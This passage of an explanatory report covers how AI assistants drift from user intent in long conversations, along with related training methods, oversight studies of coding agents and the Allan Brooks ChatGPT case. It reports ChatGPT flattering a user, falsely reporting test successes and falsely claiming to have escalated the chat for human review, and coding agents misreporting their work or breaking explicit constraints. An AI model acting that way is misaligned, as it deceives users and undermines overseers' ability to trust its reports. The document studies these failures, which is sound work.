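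The researchers also tried restating only the requirements currently in force. GPT-5.5 solved 80 percent of the database problems when the whole request came in one message, but 65 percent after task switches. When every user message included a correct statement of the current request, it solved 75 percent, recovering two-thirds of the loss. A reminder to reread the conversation helped less. The restatement also recovered considerably more of the loss than GPT-4o regained when the user repeated everything at every turn. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it makes sense that a short, current statement would work better than an ever-longer list of old messages.

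The researchers wrote those statements from the known answers. In real work somebody else would have to write them, and the assistant could produce a first draft. When GPT-5.1 had to say after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98 percent of the time after two new facts, 96 percent after two revisions and 82 percent after two switches. That is good enough for a draft if the user checks it. Without a check, almost one statement in five would be wrong after two switches, and a few lines are much quicker to check than sixteen pages.

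*SpecPath* (2026) tested coding agents by giving them the same final requirements through different series of revisions. Their average accuracy hardly changed, but in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded when given the requirements directly, it failed after at least one equivalent series of revisions. Much of this may be luck, since an agent with a 90 percent chance of success regardless of the revisions would fail at least once in four attempts about 34 percent of the time. Even so, a user cannot assume that an agent will produce the same program after a few changes of plan as it would from a clear specification.

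### Training a model to copy its own better answers

A model that fails at a task in a conversation can often solve it when a single message contains the whole task. The model can therefore serve as its own teacher in training, a technique called self-distillation. Chen and colleagues used self-distillation to train models to follow active intent.

They started with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy never changes and sees the complete task in one message, with whichever requirement the user settled on. For the onions, that means 4 bags if the user rejected the change and 2 if she accepted it. The student copy sees the whole conversation and writes the final answer. At each position in that answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token, and then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The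 measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(S, T) = ½ KL(S ‖ M) + ½ KL(T ‖ M), where M is the average of S and T

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum of P × log(P / Q) over all possible tokens

Here S and T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and the divergence is zero when they are identical. Suppose the user has rejected the 2 bags, the answer has reached "The chef spent $", and the student gives "150" a probability of 0.6 and "300" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is about 0.19. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.03. The student gets this feedback on every token, which is far more informative than a single mark for the whole answer.

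In the four open models that Chen and colleagues trained, self-distillation raised average accuracy by 10.8 points to 51.1 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for ordinary training on the teacher's correct answers. The gain was largest for software commands, at 21.5 points. The method helped less with the confusion that gave the paper its title than with conversations in general. For rejected changes, it was no better than ordinary training (38.6 versus 39.1 percent), and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on math problems with a rejected change fell from 37.9 to 23.3 percent.

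Two earlier papers used self-distillation for tasks that arrive in pieces but where the user never changes the request. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trained the replies in the middle of the conversation. The teacher is given the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's earlier replies, so the student learns to answer as if its earlier guesses were not there. Qwen2.5-7B's score on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8 to 66.1 percent. As a share of its score on whole tasks, this was a rise from 66.5 to 84.1 percent.

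In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models on example conversations in which the assistant holds back its answer, or asks for a specific missing fact, until it has enough information. They then applied self-distillation on the final answer. On math problems, five models reached 92 to 100 percent of the accuracy they had shown when given everything in one message. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 44.7 to 55.6 percent with the first stage alone and to 71.7 percent with both. Conversations also became up to a third shorter, because the models no longer wrote long solutions based on invented facts.

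These results are much better than those from the training on active intent, where the same Llama model solved only 54.4 percent of the math problems in the version without changes. The tests were not identical, but learning to wait may explain part of the difference. Waiting is harder to apply outside math. A model can learn to recognize when a word problem's last number has arrived, but a report has no clear point at which the instructions are complete, and the council employee would not want an assistant that put off writing until she had thought of everything.

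All these methods also need a complete and correct statement of the task during training. The researchers had one because they started with the whole problem and split it into pieces. Most real conversations have no such statement. Chen and colleagues suggest building one from the user's messages and decisions, with people reviewing the unclear cases. This would require keeping track of the task in those conversations before a model could be trained to do it.

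### From seven turns to several weeks

These experiments give the same model the same problem and change only the delivery, so they can show that splitting a task, or raising a change and then rejecting it, lowers accuracy. This happens even when nothing is missing, since the conversations fit easily into the context window and no session ends partway through. Dropped passages and outdated notes would cause further losses.

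These experiments are much less useful for predicting how often real projects go wrong. Every test problem was fully specified before the conversation began, and nearly all the tests give credit only for a correct final result. In the bus report, the employee worked out some of her requirements as she went along, and nobody could mark the result simply right or wrong. A score for a single answer also cannot show gradual drift.

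The simulated users also leave out most of what a person contributes. In Intent-Eval, their instructions describe them as "inherently lazy" and tell them not to ask questions and to ignore anything the assistant has calculated or guessed. The objection that Liu and colleagues raised also applies here. With such a user, only the assistant can notice or correct mistakes, so the scores measure how well it manages alone. Real users do step in, and chat logs contain many of their repairs.

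Real work may go better or worse than the experiments. Laban and colleagues believe their simulations understate the problem, because real people misunderstand terms, give up in frustration, or never supply all the information. Liu and colleagues would expect real people to do better, because people correct wrong assumptions. Both could be right, since people probably catch wrong assumptions more easily in a short answer than in a long draft.

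More realistic simulated users would help settle this. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol reliably stated its requirements when it played a user, but its messages passed for a real person's in only 10 percent of conversations. They trained a smaller model to do both by rewarding it for covering the task and for evading a detector trained to recognize simulated users. It succeeded at both in 46 percent of conversations, compared with 14 percent for the best earlier simulator. Its training conversations had at most five user messages, so it was not trained to simulate someone who works on the same report for two weeks.

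## A three-week chatbot collaboration on a false mathematical discovery, 2025

The simulated users in those experiments never asked whether an answer was right. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the mathematics they were developing together was real. ChatGPT said yes each time, and he spent three weeks on a false discovery. Brooks later gave the conversation to The New York Times because he wanted AI companies to stop their chatbots from behaving this way. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) uses the conversation to reconstruct what happened.

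The conversation took 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. In more than 5,000 exchanges, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote over a million. Brooks typically wrote a sentence or two, and ChatGPT replied with about 200 words.

### From pi to a warning about encryption

Brooks had used chatbots for a couple of years. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that he had asked them things like "My dog ate shepherd's pie — is he gonna die?" On May 6 his son showed him a video about memorizing 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms.

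The discussion moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considered that reply the point where ChatGPT's tone changed from straightforward and accurate to flattering. Over the following days the claims grew, and each depended on an earlier one being true.

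| New claim | What it took for granted |
|---|---|
| Brooks's idea of numbers that change over time could transform mathematics | His remark about physics was a real insight |
| The framework, "chronoarithmics", has uses in logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics | The framework is sound |
| It can break the encryption that protects payments and private messages | The framework applies to cryptography, and ChatGPT's tests of it worked |
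| Brooks must warn governments and security experts | The encryption is broken |
| Experts are not answering because the findings are so serious, and a security agency is probably watching him | The warnings are correct |

ChatGPT began the encryption work by writing real programs. When these made little progress, it falsely reported success. It then drafted messages to security professionals and government agencies, and Brooks sent them. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof.

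### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks had doubts from the first night. About eight hours after the question on pi, he asked ChatGPT for its honest opinion and asked whether he sounded delusional. It replied, "Not even remotely crazy" (also quoted in Futurism), and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Near the end of the three weeks, he asked whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and ChatGPT answered, "The work is sound."

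Brooks wanted an expert's opinion, but the experts he had written to still had not replied. So he described the project to Gemini, a Google chatbot that he used at work. Gemini put the chances that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took this answer back to ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that the discovery was not real. "You have truly failed in your purpose," he wrote to it. He has described the moment he understood this as "totally devastating".

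Brooks's three weeks of work on a false discovery were a case of drift, since he never chose to spend them that way and, on reflection, did not want to. He was the one who kept checking for drift, and about one exchange in a hundred was a request to check the direction of the work. But until the last week, he was asking the chatbot to check its own work.

### What Adler found in the transcript

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for about four years, including on safety, obtained the full transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. He used classifiers, developed by OpenAI with MIT, that label messages for particular behaviors. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed that he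 was unique.

If Adler drew the sample at random, these rates should be within about five points of the rates for the whole transcript. The uniqueness rate is more informative than the agreement rate. An assistant helping with a recipe would also agree with most of what the user says, but it would have no reason to call the user special in nine out of ten messages.

Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to report the conversation. Once Brooks had realized what was going on, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the session was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident", but it had no way to do this. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed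 that it had not. A user who believes that a reviewer already has the case may not report it. Brooks did report it repeatedly, and OpenAI's support team mostly sent him generic replies, including advice on personalization settings.

Adler wanted companies to use the safety tools they already have. OpenAI's classifiers could have detected the excessive validation as it happened, but nothing in the company's safety process acted on them. He also asked for properly staffed support teams and for gentle prompts to end long sessions and start new ones. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

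### Why neither of them noticed

Brooks was right to ask for proof, but he depended on ChatGPT for the theory, the programs that tested it and the interpretation of the results, whereas the technicians of 1987 took their own measurements. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the formulas for The New York Times, noticed that they mixed precise technical terms with informal uses of the same words. A mathematician would see that as a warning sign, but other readers would probably see only long, well-organized answers. Brooks had not finished high school, and people recover more easily from an assistant's mistakes in a field they know.

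The people around him could not provide an independent check. His best friend followed the work through screenshots and became caught up in it too. He might have taken the experts' silence as a warning, but ChatGPT had already explained it as a sign of how serious the findings were.

ChatGPT produced each reply from a conversation that already contained its earlier praise and its reported successes. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" because they continue the scene they are given. The same dependence on earlier replies lowered models' scores in the experiments with tasks that arrive in pieces, where the wrong guesses were about a subject as mundane as snowballs. Training added to the problem because people who rate replies tend to prefer flattering ones. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update after users complained of its flattery.

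A chain of claims can be very unlikely as a whole even if each claim seems probable to someone who accepts the earlier ones, just as an agent that makes 50 sensible choices is unlikely to get them all right. This helps explain why ChatGPT, which was assessing the latest step, answered so differently from Gemini, which received the whole chain at once.

### How a model's character shifts

On the fifth day Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he was rich. By then its messages read more like those of a partner in a thriller than like a reference work. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured this kind of change inside language models.

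A language model can write as many different characters, and developers train it to keep to one, a helpful assistant. As it writes, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The team instructed three open models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behavior. This gave them a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

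Other models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The movement depended on more than the conversation's length. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model's character therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, though users are also responding to what the model wrote before. In one test, Qwen 3 32B was playing a broker of inside information when a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful request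 about half the time.

The researchers also tried holding the models in place, using a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the position up to 5.

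Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts designed to draw the models into a harmful role, and it did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a conversation in which a user came to believe he was developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned his family was worried. Without the cap, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," but with it the model answered cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior.

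These mid-sized models had no reasoning training and talked to simulated users for 15 turns, far fewer than the 5,000 exchanges in Brooks's conversation. Much of his conversation was also about mathematics and programs, and technical questions were among those that kept the models in their usual character. A shift in character may therefore explain ChatGPT's dramatic tone better than it explains the false test results. Capping could not have checked those results, since a model can stay in its usual character and still approve a bad proof.

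### What OpenAI has changed

In early August 2025, OpenAI said that its GPT-4o model had in some cases failed to recognize signs of delusion, and began showing users reminders to take a break during long sessions. On August 26, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

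The post also described someone who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because they felt invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI conceded that the chatbot might play along, and planned an update that would make it explain the danger and recommend rest. This example is closer to what happened to Brooks, who was excited for most of the three weeks. ChatGPT recognized his distress only after he told it that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse".

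In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) stated that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be related to mental distress. The new version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 92 percent of the time on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, compared with 27 percent for the August version. OpenAI also reported over 95 percent reliability in a test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

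OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, made in May 2026, in which a separate model writes short "safety summaries" of worrying statements and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI says the summaries and new training together improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. The work covers only those dangers, so a false discovery would not trigger a summary unless the user also seemed likely to hurt themselves or someone else.

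The company made all of these measurements itself. Adler warned in a post quoted by Santa Clara University that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on them.

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same increasingly delusional conversation, cut to three lengths. One of the researchers told Futurism that the simulated user began with curiosity about eccentric but harmless ideas, much as Brooks did. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro responded badly and tended to get worse with more history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded well, and the longer history made them more cautious.

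A larger test found that a longer conversation history usually makes models' replies more harmful. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content when given a longer history.

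The two tests used different conversations and models, which may explain the disagreement. Both are also limited because the histories contain replies that the tested model did not write. They measure how a model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether it would have objected on the first evening.

### Asking a reader without the history

Hill and Freedman looked into why Brooks's question to Gemini had worked. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and had each write the next reply. Both responded much like ChatGPT, whichever point in the conversation they picked up from. At the point where Brooks had written that he was obsessed with the work and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The test was small and the models are now old, but it suggests that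 Gemini had helped because it was new to the conversation, and that even a short piece of the history removed that advantage.

A fresh reader is good at catching a conclusion that looks wrong as a whole, but is much less useful when the result of the drift looks normal. A newcomer would see nothing strange in a sixteen-page report in favor of closing a rural bus line unless they knew that the council wanted ten neutral pages.

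The fresh reader also doesn't know about the decisions made along the way. If it saw the council employee's draft but not her decision from the third day, it might well recommend a longer section on school transport. It would also miss warning signs spread over several conversations, which is why OpenAI introduced its safety summaries. If longer histories make the better models more cautious, as Nicholls and colleagues found, the fresh reader loses that benefit too.

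Much also depends on what the user shares. Brooks already had doubts when he described the whole project, including what it could supposedly do. If he had pasted in a single formula and asked for clearer notation, he would probably have got only that.

A new chat may not be fresh, either, because ChatGPT had recently gained a memory, on by default, that carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. Users can also carry things over themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had ChatGPT write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Half of the 4,761 conversations in that study had 14 messages or fewer, so frequent new chats did not protect the participants. Adler's prompts to start again would help most if the new chat were empty.

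The council employee could get most of the benefit by giving a second reader the draft, the goal, the page limit and the decisions still in force, but not the conversation that produced the draft. Someone would have to keep a list of those decisions. She would also have to judge the comments herself, since a reader with so little context will sometimes object to things she chose deliberately.

### How far the case generalizes

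Brooks's case is unusual, since few people talk to a chatbot for 14 hours a day, and those who examined it disagree about what happened to him. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for The New York Times saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, disputes that cannabis played a part. His therapist told the newspaper that he did not consider Brooks psychotic or clinically delusional.

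Other people have had similar experiences. Brooks now helps moderate a support group with about 200 members. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them recruited from a support group. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. A language model labeled the messages, agreeing with the researchers' own labels about 78 percent of the time. By its count, the chatbots told users in 37.5 percent of replies that they or their ideas had grand significance. The study shows that the pattern recurs, but not how often long conversations end this way, because it included only people who reported harm.

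OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 comes closer to a rate. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. The company cautions that such rare signs are hard to detect and that its count includes false alarms. The figure also includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

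For ordinary work, the case is better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. An employee who asks "Is this balanced?" in the conversation that produced her draft is making the same kind of check Brooks made, and the answer will draw on the earlier replies in that conversation. But she is better placed than he was in other ways, because she knows the bus line and the councillors, can look up the published figures, and can have a colleague read the report before it goes out. Brooks looked for such a reader, but for three weeks only the mathematician who asked for proof replied.

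## Who decides what in coding sessions, 2025–2026

Brooks had no way to test ChatGPT's mathematics himself. People who work with coding agents can usually run the program and see whether it works. Their tools also keep detailed logs, so researchers can study who directed the work in many ordinary sessions.

The largest such study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Just over half of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing programs. About 13 percent produced analysis or prose, so some of these users were doing work much like the bus report.

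### Planning decisions and execution decisions

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a language model read the transcripts. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into two kinds. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions are about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions in a session.

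Suppose the council employee gives the bus report to an agent. She asks for a one-page comparison with neighboring towns that uses only published figures. The agent decides to organize it by cost, so she has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75 percent. The agent then chooses the towns, the years and the layout of the table. If it picks three towns that have closed their rural lines, that one execution decision may affect the report more than all three of hers. The percentages cannot show who had more influence on the result because they count every decision equally. They also leave out most of the work of noticing drift, since a user who reads the output closely and finds nothing wrong has made no decision for the model to list.

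A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took an average of ten actions per prompt. It took about eight when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. Users who left most of the planning to Claude therefore had the fewest chances, per action, to change the plan.

Users make a large decision about who does what before these sessions start, since the sessions include only work they chose to hand over. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59 percent of developers said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51 percent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, and 38 percent when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

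### What expertise changed

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of them tended to correct the other. The rating applies to the task at hand, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong. By this standard, the council employee could be an expert on the bus report without knowing how to program.

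Each prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for task type and value, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more text.

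Anthropic used a model to judge from the transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. It counted a success as verified only if hard evidence also supported it, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. It used another model to look for signs of trouble, including errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints from the user. The rates below compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject.

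| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions: verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| All sessions: at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| After trouble: verified success | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| After trouble: at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| After trouble: failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

In sessions that hit trouble, experts were almost four times as likely as novices to reach a verified success, while across all sessions they were about twice as likely. Correcting course seems to depend heavily on the person, even when the agent makes the change. Users rated intermediate had most of the experts' advantage over novices, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as good as mastery.

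Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic points out that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for.

### Grading expertise and success from the same text

Some of the link between expertise and success comes from the way Anthropic measured them. Asking Claude to run tests is a sign of expertise, and if the tests pass, they are also evidence of success. A novice might get an equally good program and leave without saying whether it works, and the session would not count as verified. The looser measure, at least partial success, depends less on such evidence and still shows a gap of about 15 points. But a model judged that too from the same transcript, and it may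 rate a session more favorably when the user sounds competent.

The recovery figures have a similar problem. User complaints count as signs of trouble, and correcting Claude counts as a sign of expertise. The troubled sessions may therefore include experts who caught a small fault early and novices for whom nothing worked. Experts would then recover more often partly because their problems were smaller.

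Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records. More than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. No such record exists for expertise, or for whether anyone went on to use the program. A session can end with passing tests and a satisfied user even though the program does something the user will regret a month later. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a person present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

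The results are therefore good evidence that people who know their subject have better sessions, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference their knowledge causes.

### From approving steps to stepping in

Anthropic's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

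Anthropic concluded that as users gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead let the agent run, stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advised against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it thought would cause friction without necessarily making anything safer.

The two trends fit this account, but the second would probably occur even if the account were wrong. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, and so seldom needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it partway. A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions for both groups, and that total might go up or down with experience.

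Experienced users interrupted Claude in 9 percent of turns, but not all of those interruptions were corrections. Across all users, 32 percent of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical context, and 5 percent changed the requirements. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they stopped the agent to correct or inform it in about 3 percent of turns. In the other turns, the user may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures as a large increase in freedom with not much more intervention.

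The most experienced users are an unusual group, too. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent hard to trust may have given up long before reaching 750. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before releasing it. The bus report can't be tested like that, so an employee who let the agent run would have to read the report to find the drift.

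Interviews and surveys suggest that experienced developers also do more of their supervising before the agent starts. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put their effort into detailed plans so that they could wait for the result instead of monitoring the work, and one let agents run "for days without interruption". A participant in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found it better to settle the design first than to change the code later. *Waypoint* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that experienced developers keep control through detailed delegation and strategic oversight, while novices swing between relying on the agent too much and avoiding it.

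There is strong evidence that people stop approving each step, but it is less clear that they watch the agent instead. Some write a plan in advance and check the result against it at the end. This can work well if the plan is good, but nobody is there to notice if the agent departs from it partway through.

### Who stops whom

Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

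Outside researchers found the reverse. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent's rate is close to the 2 percent of turns in which chat assistants asked for clarification. The researchers were surprised that Claude stopped so much less often than Anthropic had reported. But Anthropic sampled all its interactive users, not just volunteers, and the two teams may also have counted different things as a question. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs, it is unclear whether Claude or the user stops the work more often.

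Neither count includes the most common kind of correction, which comes after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work in about 46 percent of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. That is roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. Many of these objections are ordinary debugging, such as a report that a button still doesn't work, and have nothing to do with drift. But they show that users mostly correct the agent by reacting to its results.

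Users objected at about the same rate in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, so they were not passive. But an automatic scanner found that their projects gained 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that people object to what they can see, and a security flaw seldom shows when the program runs normally.

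### Who puts the agent right

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined such objections more closely in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, and kept 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection showed that the agent had gone wrong. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38 percent of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, and misreported its own work in 23 percent, usually by announcing success too early. An episode could fall into more than one category.

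Forgetting seldom appeared to be the cause. The model attributed only 4 percent of the episodes to the agent failing to carry forward earlier context, and 36 percent to the agent not following instructions it had clearly received. The model's labels for causes matched the researchers' only 72 percent of the time, and sessions were short, with a median of three to five user messages in the main tools. Still, the result agrees with the experiments in which models had all the facts in the conversation and used them badly. To hold the frame, an agent has to act on an instruction as well as keep it available.

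Only 9 percent of the episodes had a visible fix. In 91 percent of those, the agent made the fix after the developer objected, and in only 3 percent the agent corrected itself. This comparison is unfair to the agents because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer had complained, which excluded any mistake the agent caught before anyone noticed. The figures do support the conclusion that once a mistake has reached the user, the user nearly always has to start the repair.

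### Where the requirements came from

In Anthropic's study, people made most of the planning decisions, but Claude may have prepared the options they chose from. When Claude stops to offer two approaches and the user picks one, a count based on the final choice attributes the decision to the user, although Claude wrote both options. One developer surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) had agents write plans and thought carefully about the implications before giving "a thumbs up". Many of the ideas in the plans this developer approved must have come from the agents.

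Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a method called CoTrace to follow ideas back to their source. It represents a goal as a desired outcome, such as a travel plan, together with requirements that a reader can check one by one, such as a rest stop after lunch. Language models carry out the analysis in four steps:

- They split each message into single actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
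- They list the requirements and record who created, revised or deleted each one.
- For each requirement, they look for earlier actions that influenced it. An action that directly stated or changed the requirement scores 4 or 5, and one that only prompted it scores 1 to 3.
- They add up the scores for each party and each role.

The last step uses this formula:

M(p, role, r) = the sum of I(a → r) over all actions a that party p performed in that role

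Here r is a requirement and I(a → r) is the influence of action a on it. In an invented example, the assistant suggests giving the cost per passenger throughout the bus report, and the employee then asks for it. Her request scores 5 and the assistant's suggestion scores 3, so the assistant gets 3 of the 8 points for shaping, or about 38 percent.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with chatbots from five companies, about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The assistants did 11 to 26 percent of the goal shaping, depending on the task, and 96 to 99 percent of the execution. This split resembles Anthropic's, although the products and units differ. The assistants rarely set the overall goal, but their share rose as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. They tended to add technical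 constraints and checks that users seldom mentioned.

The 11 to 26 percent probably understates the assistants' influence. Suppose the assistant includes the cost per passenger in a draft table without first suggesting it, and the employee likes it and asks for it everywhere. The formula counts drafting as execution, so the table's 3 points go to execution and the employee gets all the credit for shaping. Assistants often influence goals this way. Of 30 sampled requirements that users stated under an assistant's influence, 18 were reactions to a draft, a plan or other material the assistant had supplied.

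CoTrace also detects only what someone states. In logs of agents working on writing, data analysis and planning, the agents introduced 5 to 18 percent of the requirements, compared with 33 to 47 percent for chatbots on the same kinds of task. Kim and colleagues concluded that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but the agents may instead have made similar choices without announcing them. In simulations, requiring an agent to send a message before each action raised its share of the requirements from 24.5 to 42.9 percent. Some of that increase must be new proposals, but some may be choices the agent would otherwise have made silently. The employee can turn down a proposal to compare her town with three that closed their lines, but if the agent makes that choice silently, she has to notice it in the draft.

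Vague instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers told a simulated user to be unsure of its preferences and reveal them slowly, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent. A person who says little about what she wants leaves the assistant to decide much of the goal as well as do the work. The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. But the quality scores came from preset measures for each task, which don't capture whether a real user would have endorsed the goal.

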